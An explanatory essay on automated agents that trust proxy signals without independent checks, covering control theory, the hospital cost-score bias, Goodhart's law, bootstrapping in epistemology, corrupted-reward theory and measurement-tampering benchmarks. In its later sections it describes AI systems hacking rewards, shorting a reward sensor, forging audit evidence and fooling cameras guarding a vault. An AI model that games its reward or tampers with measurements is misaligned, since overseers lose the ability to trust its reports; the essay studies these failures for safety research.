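# AI agents that act on surveillance signals without checking them against ground truth

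## The signal, the fact it stands for, and the independent check

Automated systems usually make decisions using records that stand in for facts about the world. Software that directs police patrols uses crime reports to estimate how much crime there is, a video service uses past clicks to judge whether viewers are satisfied, and an AI agent that edits files uses the messages its tools return to determine what a file now contains. The record often matches the fact. When it doesn't, a system that uses only the record will carry on as before, and its decisions may produce more misleading records. Control engineers, statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers have each studied parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

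Let *T* be the true state of the world, such as the temperature of a room, and let *S* be a signal of it, also called a proxy, such as the number on a sensor. The agent is the person or program that makes the decision, and it observes *S* but never *T*. It then takes an action, *A*, which may change *T*, *S* or both. An independent check compares the signal in a particular case with ground truth, a separate measurement of the fact.

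| System | Fact | Signal | Action | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Sensor reading | Heat more or less | Thermometer across the room |
| Health programme | Illness | Past medical cost | Offer extra care | Diagnoses and laboratory tests |
| Patrol software | Crime | Recorded incidents | Send officers | Survey of victims |
| Video service | Satisfaction | Clicks, viewing time | Recommend a video | Survey of viewers |
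| File-editing agent | Contents of the file | Tool's "success" message | Report the job done | Reading the file |

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, make the same distinction between target and proxy for software that advises human decision-makers. Employers use supervisors' reviews as a proxy for job performance, and courts use re-arrests as a proxy for reoffending. Researchers commonly ignore this distinction. Of 72 experiments on joint human and AI decisions that the team reviewed, 66 treated the proxy as if it were the target and also assumed that decisions had no effect on outcomes.

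### A thermostat beside the heater

Suppose a thermostat's sensor sits next to the heater and reads 3 degrees above the air in the rest of the room. The owner sets the thermostat to 20. It adds heat when the reading is below 20 and stops when the reading is above, so the reading settles at 20 and the room at 17. The US Department of Energy warns householders about a milder form of this problem and recommends placing the thermostat on an interior wall, away from sunlight, drafts and windows, to prevent "ghost readings".

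The controller in this example works perfectly, and a stronger one would do slightly more harm. Boyd's Stanford lecture *Feedback control systems* gives the arithmetic. Let *L* be the loop gain, which is how strongly the controller responds to an error multiplied by how much that response changes the temperature. Feedback reduces the effect of an outside disturbance to 1/(1 + *L*) of what it would otherwise be. With *L* = 10, a 5 °F fall in the surrounding air cools Boyd's heated plate by only about 0.45 °F. However, a sensor error *d* shifts the true temperature by −*dL*/(1 + *L*), so stronger feedback passes on more of the error. If a sensor reads 3 degrees high, *L* = 10 leaves the room 2.7 degrees too cold and *L* = 100 leaves it 2.97 degrees too cold.

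Taking more readings does not correct the 3-degree error. Suppose each reading also varies at random, with a standard deviation of half a degree. The average of 100 readings then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√100, or 0.05 degrees, and the average of 10,000 readings has one of 0.005. The average gets closer to 20 while the room stays at 17. Averaging reduces random noise but not systematic error, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as the mean of infinitely many repeated measurements minus the true value. A single reading from a cheap thermometer across the room, accurate to within a degree, would fall between 16 and 18 and so rule out 20.

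### Three separate faults

The sensor's problem is *mismeasurement*, because it measures the air beside the heater and the owner cares about the air in the rest of the room. Two other problems are possible in the same room. The first is *selective observation*. If the sensor transmits only while the heater runs, the log can't show how cold the room was while the heater was off. The second is the agent's *influence* on its own signal. The heater warms the sensor, so the error depends on what the thermostat does. On a freezing night the heater works harder, the gap might widen from 3 degrees to 5, and the room would drop to 15. In other cases the agent influences the fact that the signal stands for.

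For a numerical signal one can write all this as

*S* = *T* + *b*(*A*) + *e*,

where *e* is random noise and *b* is a systematic error that may vary with the action. Mismeasurement means that *b* is not zero. Influence means that *b*, or *T* itself, changes with *A*. Selective observation means that *S* exists only for some values of *A*.

Lending shows how easily the three occur together. A bank uses credit scores to judge who can repay, but the scores measure that ability imperfectly. It learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. And charging a risky borrower a higher interest rate makes default more likely. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) covers the last two effects and identifies five places where a decision can feed back into the process that produced it. A decision can change who turns up next time, as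 when speakers with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them. It can change the person, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions, or only the person's visible features, such as a credit score. It can change the outcome before anyone observes it. Or it can determine which cases enter the training data. The team checked the list against 24 papers, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) repeats the same five after a review of 27. The list omits mismeasurement, such as the imperfect credit scores, because it can occur without a feedback loop.

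The faults should be kept apart because they need different repairs. Mismeasurement needs a better measure, selective observation needs records of the neglected cases, and neither repair fixes the other fault. Influence is harder to repair because the quality of the signal then differs from one action to another. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) makes this point about medical treatments, where signal and fact can even move in opposite directions. The paper notes that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may raise medical costs while improving the patient's health, so anyone who uses cost as a measure of illness would conclude that the programme makes people sicker.

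### Medical cost as a signal of illness

The best-documented case of mismeasurement on its own comes from American hospitals in the 2010s. Many ran programmes that gave patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places were expensive, so health systems bought software to score patients by need. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inner workings of one widely used product. It was meant to find people with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, which insurance claims record well and which rise with illness.

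The team gathered scores, claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The team then compared the scores with each patient's later costs and with how ill each patient was, judged by the number of active chronic conditions and by measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

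The software's scores reflected cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. With the same number of conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, distrust, and doctors' own biases as likely reasons. An accurate forecast of cost therefore had to understate illness among Black patients, even though race was not among the inputs.

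A better prediction model would not have helped. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment for this situation, the Oracle Test, in which you imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask which concerns remain. In the hospital's case, the whole disparity remains. The disparity also didn't depend on feedback, since it would have been there on the first day of use.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is probably an upper estimate of what a working replacement would achieve, because it treats the number of chronic conditions as the full measure of need and assumes that number can be known in advance. In a more practical comparison, the researchers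 trained one model to predict cost and another to predict chronic conditions. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% under the first and 26.7% under the second. Doctors saw patients' records alongside the scores but corrected little. Of the people actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with equal scores. A new training target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the rest of the model unchanged.

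### Drift and Goodhart's law

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as colder winters, rising prices or new illnesses. Engineers call this drift and usually respond by retraining on recent data. The test for telling drift from influence and selective observation is whether the data would have been different if the agent had decided differently. Pagan and colleagues say that if new cases enter the data set whatever the agent decides, the system has memory but no feedback loop through the training data. Retraining works in that case, but it adds more of the same distortion when the agent's decisions determine which cases enter.

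Goodhart's law is more closely related. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that central banks had targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down. The oil shock and the jump in inflation could be expected to weaken them somewhat, but the targeted measures seemed to have failed worst. Since every measure went through the oil shock and only some had been targets, comparing them roughly separates the effect of targeting from general drift. Goodhart describes the law as a throwaway line based on limited observation.

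Later work has made Goodhart's law more exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional effect can be computed by treating the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, the goal plus a discrepancy, as in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). If *G* and *ξ* are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, the expected value of *G* given *M* is *M*/2. The cases with the highest scores are then on average only half as good as their scores suggest, because high scores tend to combine a high *G* with a positive discrepancy. This is a weak Goodhart effect, since a higher score still means a better case on average. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the relation reverses among the top scores, and raising *M* further lowers *G*. *The Strong,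 Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that dependence doesn't change the type of effect when both tails are light.

All of these results concern what happens to a measure once it is used for selection or as a target. The hospital's error was not Goodhart's law, because medical cost was a poor guide to illness among Black patients before anyone used it to select patients. The two problems overlap where people change their behaviour in response to a target, which is one form of influence.

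### Ground truth as a matter of degree

Ground truth here means the best available measurement of the fact, gathered in a way the agent's decisions do not affect. It need not be perfect. Victim survey respondents forget or withhold things, inspectors overlook defects, and a database may return an out-of-date copy. These sources still qualify because the agent does not cause their errors.

If the thermometer across the room always reads 1 degree low, the sensor shows 4 degrees more than the thermometer while the heater is running, which overstates the sensor's error. When the heater is off, the sensor reads correctly and the difference is 1 degree. Subtracting 1 from 4 gives the heater's exact contribution of 3 degrees. A steady error in the check therefore cancels out of any comparison between actions. The error of a second sensor on the same shelf would not cancel, because it would change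 with the heater.

Obermeyer and colleagues needed health measures that were independent of the score. If the care programme had changed patients' blood pressure or blood sugar much within the year, those measurements would have depended on the score and been hard to use to judge it. The team ran several tests to rule out a large effect. The count of conditions probably still depends somewhat on access to care, since a doctor can diagnose only patients who come in, so it may understate illness among people who get less care. The researchers also grant that health has no single precise measure.

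Some facts are harder to measure than others. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from targets that are measurable in principle but hard to measure in practice, such as a detailed assessment of each patient's needs. Collecting more data on people also raises privacy and consent concerns.

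Policing, recommender systems and software agents are useful test cases because ground truth is harder to check in some than in others. No survey counts every crime, viewers can report their own satisfaction only roughly, and a program can usually read the file. The main fault also differs. In policing it is selective observation, in recommender systems it is influence, and in software agents it is mismeasurement, as when an agent treats a "success" message as proof that the job is finished.

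## Why a signal cannot vouch for its own reliability

The owner of the thermostat can find the sensor's 3-degree error with a second thermometer. Philosophers have long argued about what someone can learn without one. Their standard example, which Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, concerns a driver called Roxanne, who relies on her car's fuel gauge and has never checked it. The gauge does work, but Roxanne has no reason to think so and no reason to doubt it. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her daily reasoning:

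1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the reading matches the contents of the tank.

On another day the gauge may read "half", but the last line always shows a match. After some weeks Roxanne has recorded many matches and no mismatches, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, so a reliabilist has to accept that her beliefs about the reading and the tank are justified. Those two beliefs logically imply that the reading matches the tank, yet she has found out nothing about the gauge. Titelbaum shows that the problem remains even without the final generalisation from some days to all days. If Roxanne knows beforehand that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, one look at the dashboard lets her deduce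 that it is always right.

The fault is easier to see in a general version, for any agent that has only a signal *S* of some fact *T*:

1. All the agent's evidence about *T* comes from *S*.
2. To find out whether *S* is accurate, the agent has to compare *S* with *T*.
3. The value of *T* that it uses in the comparison therefore comes from *S*.
4. So the comparison produces a match whether or not *S* is accurate.
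5. A result that would be the same either way is no evidence for either.

It follows that the agent cannot learn from such comparisons whether *S* is accurate.

A probability calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose Roxanne starts out 50% confident that the gauge is accurate. Her procedure is certain to yield ten matches in ten days whether the gauge is accurate or faulty. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of those two probabilities, which is 1, so she stays at 50%. Now suppose she checks the gauge against a dipstick, and that an accurate gauge would agree with the dipstick 95% of the time and a faulty one 40% of the time. One agreement raises her confidence to 70%, and three on separate days raise it to 93%. A single disagreement at the start would have lowered it to 8%.

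Titelbaum bases a general test on this possibility of losing. An investigation is "no-lose" if the investigator starts with no justification for a claim, knows the investigation will provide none against it, and knows it will provide some if the claim is true. Titelbaum argues that, apart from odd cases such as memory loss, a correct theory of justification should not allow such investigations. In one illustration, a king has heard that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The king will hear love stories in either case, so they give him no evidence about the rumor, even if every story is true.

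### Easy knowledge and the "No Feedback" principle

The problem is not limited to reliabilism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes Stewart Cohen's 2002 principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Cohen argued that theories without this principle make knowledge too easy to get. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) recounts Cohen's example of a son who worries that a red-looking table in a furniture shop may be a white table under red lights. Without checking the lights, the father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights.

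Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, uses colour vision as the example instead of a gauge. A person who doesn't know whether their colour vision works asks a friend to hold up coloured cards. The first card looks red, so the person believes it is red, counts that as a success, and moves on to the next card. Cohen grants that this test could expose some faults, since the colours might seem to shift from moment to moment. A fuel gauge that jumped from full to empty in a parked car would be just as obviously faulty. But if red things always looked green to the person, every card would still count as a success. Checking a signal only against itself can therefore expose erratic readings, but not a consistent error like the thermostat's.

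In 2010, Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule called "No Feedback" to block this reasoning. In Cohen's simplified version, when someone reasons from premises to an intermediate conclusion, and from there to a final one, the last inference fails if the premises alone do not support the final conclusion. Roxanne's premise is that the gauge reads "full", her intermediate conclusion is that the tank is full, and her final conclusion is that the gauge works. The reading alone is not evidence that the gauge works, so she may not infer that it works from her conclusion that the tank is full.

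Cohen objects that the rule forbids either too much or too little. If it covers every inference, the viewer may believe that a card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real colour, which follows directly. If it covers only generalisations from a run of cases, the viewer can still get around it. Suppose an oracle tells the viewer that colour vision is reliable if it works ten times in a row. The viewer could then deduce reliability from ten unchecked cards without generalising. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, also consider Weisberg's blanket ban unwarranted and argue that milder limits are enough.

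Cohen thinks that every step is correct but the exercise achieves nothing. Before seeing a card, the viewer can suppose that it looks red, infer that it is red, and conclude that if it looks red, it is red. The same reasoning works for every colour. The viewer therefore already has whatever reason there is to expect the card's apparent and actual colours to match, and learns only which colour it is by looking. Cohen acknowledges a drawback, which is that the viewer now has some reason to believe a fact about the world, that their colour vision is accurate, before making any observation.

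The debate continues, but Cohen and Weisberg agree on the point that matters for a system's designer, which is that counting a source's unchecked outputs as successes gives an agent no reason to trust the source more, however much it trusted the source at the start. In Weisberg's example, a woman who knows that a newspaper is reliable reads its first sentence and believes it. Believing it should not make her even slightly more confident about the second sentence.

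### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, posed an AI version of this problem in 2021. An AI system operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and the owner can judge the system only by camera footage. If the diamond disappears and a picture of it covers the lens, the footage looks the same, and a system rewarded based on the footage receives as much reward as if it had kept the diamond safe.

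The owner could ask the system, which may have worked out where the diamond is, but must train it to answer and can grade its answers only in cases where the owner knows the truth. In those cases, a system that reports what it has worked out would get the same grades as one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. The two would answer differently when the cameras mislead, but the owner cannot grade those answers.

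The vault also has a danger that Roxanne's car lacks, because a system trained to produce a certain picture is rewarded for producing it by whatever means is easiest, while Roxanne gains nothing if her gauge is wrong.

### A theorem about corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes this danger mathematically. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying to maximize a numerical reward, which is supposed to track what the designers want but sometimes does not. One real program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets for points, while losing every race. In another example, a hypothetical house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

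In their model, the agent moves among a finite set of states. Each state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward

*O*(*s*) = *C*(*s*, *R*(*s*)),

where *C* is a corruption function. In the shower, *C* turns every true reward into 1. In an uncorrupted state it leaves the true reward unchanged. The agent knows neither *R* nor *C*. Its *regret* over *t* steps is the true reward that the best policy for that environment would be expected to collect, minus the true reward that the agent itself would be expected to collect. Its *worst-case regret* is the largest regret over all the environments it might be in.

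The team calls its first result a No Free Lunch theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any agent

worst-case regret ≥ ½ × the worst-case regret of the worst possible agent.

So the most careful design can at best halve the loss that the worst design risks.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. In the mirror image, the true reward is 1 − *R*(*s*), and the corruption function first undoes this reversal and then acts as before. The observed rewards are therefore identical, so the agent behaves identically in both. If it collects a true total of *G* over *t* steps in the original, it collects *t* − *G* in the mirror image. Let *M* and *m* be the most and the least any agent could collect in the original. The most any agent could collect in the mirror image is then *t* − *m*. The agent's regret is *M* − *G* in the original and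 (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m* in the mirror image. These add up to *M* − *m* whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is at least half of *M* − *m*. Since *M* − *m* is the regret of the worst possible agent in the original, choosing the environment where it is greatest gives the bound.

Suppose the robot can either bake cakes or stand in the shower for 100 steps. In one environment, baking is worth 1 per step and showering is worth nothing. In another, the values are reversed, but the robot's readings are the same. If it bakes for *k* steps, it loses 100 − *k* in the first environment and *k* in the second. Splitting its time equally limits the worst loss to 50, and no other plan does better. The high reading in the shower doesn't help, because the robot cannot tell whether that reading or the one for cakes is false.

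Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed and the true reward. Real signals are rarely that bad, but the theorem shows that a designer has to state what the connection is. Mild assumptions are not enough. The team next assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even so, if two or more states may be corrupt, there are sets of environments in which the worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that could be corrupt. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. This holds for an agent that maximises observed reward. With almost any starting beliefs, it also holds for an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward, because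 that agent still gets no data on which states are corrupt.

### Observing a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot can therefore learn the shower's reward only in the shower, where the sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues get their positive result by dropping this restriction. In their "decoupled" version, an agent in one state receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state, often a different one. The report may come from a supervisor who occasionally evaluates a situation carefully, or from stories that show what people value.

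A case with two states shows the difference. Each true reward is either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. It observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Without decoupled reports, it can rule out only a true reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, since both states would then have to be corrupt. That leaves three possibilities. If the agent instead gets reports about both states from each state, and they all give 0 for the first and 1 for the second, those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

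More generally, let *q* be the greatest number of states that can be corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. With 2*q* + 1 reports, at most *q* are wrong, so the majority are right. If the agent maximises expected true reward, its average regret per step then shrinks towards zero.

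This recovery depends on four assumptions:

- Corruption depends on where the agent is and not on which state the report concerns. The robot may receive false reports about everything while it is in the shower, but in an uncorrupted hallway it receives a true report about the shower.
- Someone knows a safe state, or knows the limit *q*. The reports cannot supply this knowledge, because a world with no corruption and a world where every state is corrupt in the same way can produce identical reports.
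- The agent can reach enough of the states from which each reward is visible.
- Uncorrupted reports are exactly right, so that they agree with one another.

The first assumption is plausible for broken sensors but much less so for mistaken supervisors. A supervisor who wrongly believes that robots belong in the shower will give the robot the same false report in every room. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors of this kind probably need different assumptions.

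### Does every check need another check?

Sceptics can object that nobody has proved the dipstick reliable either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this worry to the ancient Greek sceptics. If Roxanne must know that a source is reliable before she learns anything from it, she has to check the dipstick, then check whatever she used to check it, and eventually rely on a source she has already used. William Alston, an American philosopher, argued that nobody can show perception, memory or reasoning to be reliable without at some point relying on the same faculty. Titelbaum reports that James Van Cleve concluded that any theory which rules out Roxanne's reasoning leads to scepticism.

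The objection is correct that Roxanne has to start by trusting something. She relies on her eyes to read the dipstick, and she cannot check all her sources without relying on any of them. But the case against her original procedure is that it included no comparison that could fail, and such a comparison does not require a proven starting point. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid made this point with the example of asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes whether or not he is. A self-graded record likewise cannot separate good sources from bad ones. Alston, who thought that circular arguments can sometimes justify a belief, noted that a crystal-ball gazer could also argue from such a record.

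Comparing the gauge with the dipstick can reveal some faults, even though neither has a certificate. A fault in only one of them would usually make the readings disagree. A fault that pushed both readings the same way would not, so agreement doesn't prove that both are accurate.

### How much agreement is worth

People often respond to doubts about one signal by adding more signals. Suppose three cameras watch the vault and always show the diamond when it is there. When it is gone, each camera has an independent 5% chance of still showing it because of a fault such as a frozen image. The chance that all three are wrong is then 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so all three are 8,000 times as likely to show the diamond if it is there as if it is gone.

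Now suppose that all three pictures pass through one computer, and that when the diamond is gone there is a 1% chance that a fault there, or a thief who has broken into it, puts a diamond on every screen. The chance of three false pictures rises from 1 in 8,000 to slightly over 1 in 100, and the ratio falls from 8,000 to about 99. In general, with *n* cameras, a separate fault of probability *p* in each and a shared fault of probability *c*, the ratio is

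1 / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ).

Extra cameras reduce *p*ⁿ but don't change *c*, so the ratio can never exceed 1/*c*. Even with a thousand cameras on this computer, it would stay below 100. Having one guard open the vault multiplies the ratio by 20, to almost 2,000, if the guard would overlook the loss 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. If *c* is 1, the ratio is 1 and agreement provides no evidence. Two temperature sensors on the same shelf by the heater are close to this case.

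The same limit applies to the majority vote among states. Five reports are enough if at most two can be wrong, but a fault shared by three of them produces a false majority.

The readings alone do not determine *c*. Cameras that always agree may all be accurate, or may all depend on the same faulty computer. Estimating *c* requires either knowing how the system is built or having cases in which someone has looked inside the vault. *c* can also change. If an AI system is rewarded when every camera shows a diamond, training favours any action that makes all the cameras fail together, so an estimate from before training may be much too low.

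### Detecting measurement tampering

Tampering might still leave traces, because a real diamond accounts for all the correct readings at once, whereas a fake may need a separate trick for each instrument. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four sets of test cases to find out whether a language model can learn to tell the difference.

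One of the sets represents the vault as short computer programs. The vault is a list that starts with an object called Diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" take turns changing things. The program then measures the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program the robber takes the diamond, but an equally hard rock remains and the protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and print the description. All three measurements come out positive even though the diamond is gone.

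The training data consist of 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, in which they may not. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive and the diamond is present. In another 10%, all three are positive but the diamond is gone, so the diamond is missing from one in five untrusted programs with three positive measurements. The researchers chose these proportions, so the data can't be used to estimate how often real systems tamper.

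A second set contains stories in which an AI must earn a given profit by a deadline. An auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and analyses the transactions, and in some stories the AI plans to forge the evidence. The measurements are predictions by OpenAI's language model GPT-4 of what the auditor would find.

The model that must detect tampering starts out able to predict the measurements. During training it is given the programs or stories and the measurements, but never the truth about the untrusted cases. The researchers score it on pairs of cases that both have all measurements positive, where one is a real success and the other is faked. The score is how often the model rates the real success higher, and guessing would give 50%.

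The difficulty resembles the vault owner's. In the trusted programs, "the diamond is there" and "all three measurements are positive" are true of exactly the same cases, so a model can learn either rule and fit the data equally well. Only the first rule works on the untrusted programs. Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four sets, but none reached the best possible performance. A model they trained on the true answers easily separated real diamonds from missing ones. The programs therefore contained the necessary information, but the other models lacked labels that distinguished the two rules.

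These results give some support to the idea of detectable traces, though in an artificial setting. The researchers created the mismatches by hand and did not train an AI to tamper. Their method also needs an independent check, which the trusted set provides. Someone has to understand the simple cases well enough to know that they involved no tampering, much as Everitt and colleagues' robot needs a state that its designers know to be safe. In the diamond programs, the trusted cases used only 29 simple templates for the players' actions, while the untrusted ones also drew on 76 harder templates that could produce tampering. The researchers could measure how well a lesson from the simple cases carried over to the hard ones because they had written the programs and kept the answers. To measure this, the owner of a real vault would have to open the door in some of the hard cases too.

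## When the agent sees only the outcomes its own decisions expose

The owner of a vault can open the door to check whether the diamond is there, but a lender that turns down an applicant can never find out whether that person would have repaid, because there is no loan to repay. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives hiring as another example of this selective observation, since an employer sees how well people do a job only if it hires them.

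### A lender that never learns

Suppose a lender gains 2 on each loan that is repaid and loses 3 on each default. If a share *p* of a group repays, the average profit per loan is 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3, which is positive only when *p* is above 60%. The lender believes that 40% of the group would repay, so it expects to lose 1 per loan and refuses everyone in the group. In fact, 80% would repay, and the lender would earn 1 per loan. But refusals produce no repayment records, so the lender's estimate stays at 40% no matter how many applicants it refuses.

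A small trial would probably end this. Suppose the lender gives its belief the same weight as evidence from ten past loans, four of them repaid. If it grants 20 trial loans and 16 borrowers repay, its estimated repayment rate rises to (4 + 16)/(10 + 20), or 67%, and it starts lending. But the lender expects the trial to cost 20, so it will not run the trial if it judges each loan separately.

If a lender expects 80% of a group to repay and only 40% do, it loses money on the loans and learns that its estimate was too high. A lender that underestimates the group and refuses to lend gets no repayment data to correct its mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. They show that anyone who learns by repeating what has worked will be biased against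 options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones.

Bad luck alone can make the lender's estimates too low. Suppose the lender makes five trial loans to each of 1,000 groups, all with a true repayment rate of 80%, and keeps lending only to groups where at least four of the five borrowers repay. About 263 groups will fail the trial. The lender's estimates for them average 55% and never change, because it makes them no more loans. Even if the lender learns the true rate for every other group, its average estimate across all 1,000 is only 73%.

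Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because the learner goes back to options that a quicker one would have dropped. Denrell and March point out that this learner also stays longer with options that really are bad. The bias can also arise without complete avoidance. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who sample the worse-looking option less often.

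### Self-confirming, self-fulfilling and self-defeating beliefs

The lender's false belief is *self-confirming*, meaning that it survives because the lender never does anything that would test it. The term comes from game theory. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe players who each respond as well as they can to their beliefs about the others, and whose beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game. Their beliefs about situations that never arise can be wrong without any player ever seeing evidence against them. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs "superstitions".

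A *self-fulfilling* belief becomes true because people act on it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Similarly, if a lender expects only 40% of a group to repay and charges a very high interest rate to cover the risk, the rate itself may push repayment down from 80% to 40%.

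A *self-defeating* belief, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy", becomes false because people act on it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) mentions predictions of disease that prompt early treatment and so help prevent the disease.

| Belief and action | Rate without the action | Rate after the action | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|---|
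| Self-confirming: "40% would repay", so no loans | 80% | No loans to repay | Nothing about this group |
| Self-fulfilling: "40% will repay", so a high interest rate | 80% | 40% | 40%, as predicted |
| Self-defeating: "30% will fall ill", so early treatment | 30% | 5% | 5%, far below the prediction |

A lender that checks its forecasts against its records will not detect either of its false beliefs. In the self-confirming case, its score depends only on the people it accepted. If it accepts a second group, predicts that 90% of them will repay, and 90% do, its forecasts match its records perfectly. In the self-fulfilling case, the records do cover the group in question, but the high interest rate has made the outcomes match the forecast. More loans at that rate would produce more matching outcomes, so the lender has to offer some applicants the ordinary rate to test its belief. The clinic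 has the reverse problem, because a correct forecast of what would happen without treatment looks wrong once patients are treated.

Merton wrote that a self-fulfilling prophecy perpetuates a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the actual events as proof. His main example was American trade unions that excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of these workers with little other work, so some did break strikes. Merton reported that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted Black workers.

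Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turns that comparison into a general test of whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. In one well-known experiment, researchers picked pupils at random, told teachers that these pupils had high potential, and later compared their results with those of their classmates. Without such a comparison, the people involved can easily be misled, because beliefs often do follow the facts, and some banks fail because they really are insolvent.

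In intensive care, predictions can be hard to check against ground truth. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest. Nobody can know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or another fatal event, such as organ failure, came first. If doctors expect a patient not to recover and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and the death seems to confirm their prediction. A model that counts all these deaths as failures to recover mostly learns to predict when doctors will stop treatment.

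For patients whose treatment was stopped, Shen and colleagues used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chances if it had continued. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave substantially different probabilities for the patients whose treatment was stopped. The team stresses that the experts' estimates are opinions. They can therefore expose a disagreement between models, but they can't establish which model is right.

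### Retraining on accepted cases

Retraining on new records can make selective observation worse, even if the lender's decisions have no effect on anyone's ability to repay. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with a small example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants have a feature *x* = −1 and one in ten has *x* = 1. The lender's model has one adjustable number, *θ*, between 0 and some maximum *B*. It estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−*θx*)), and the lender accepts anyone whose estimated chance is at least 50%.

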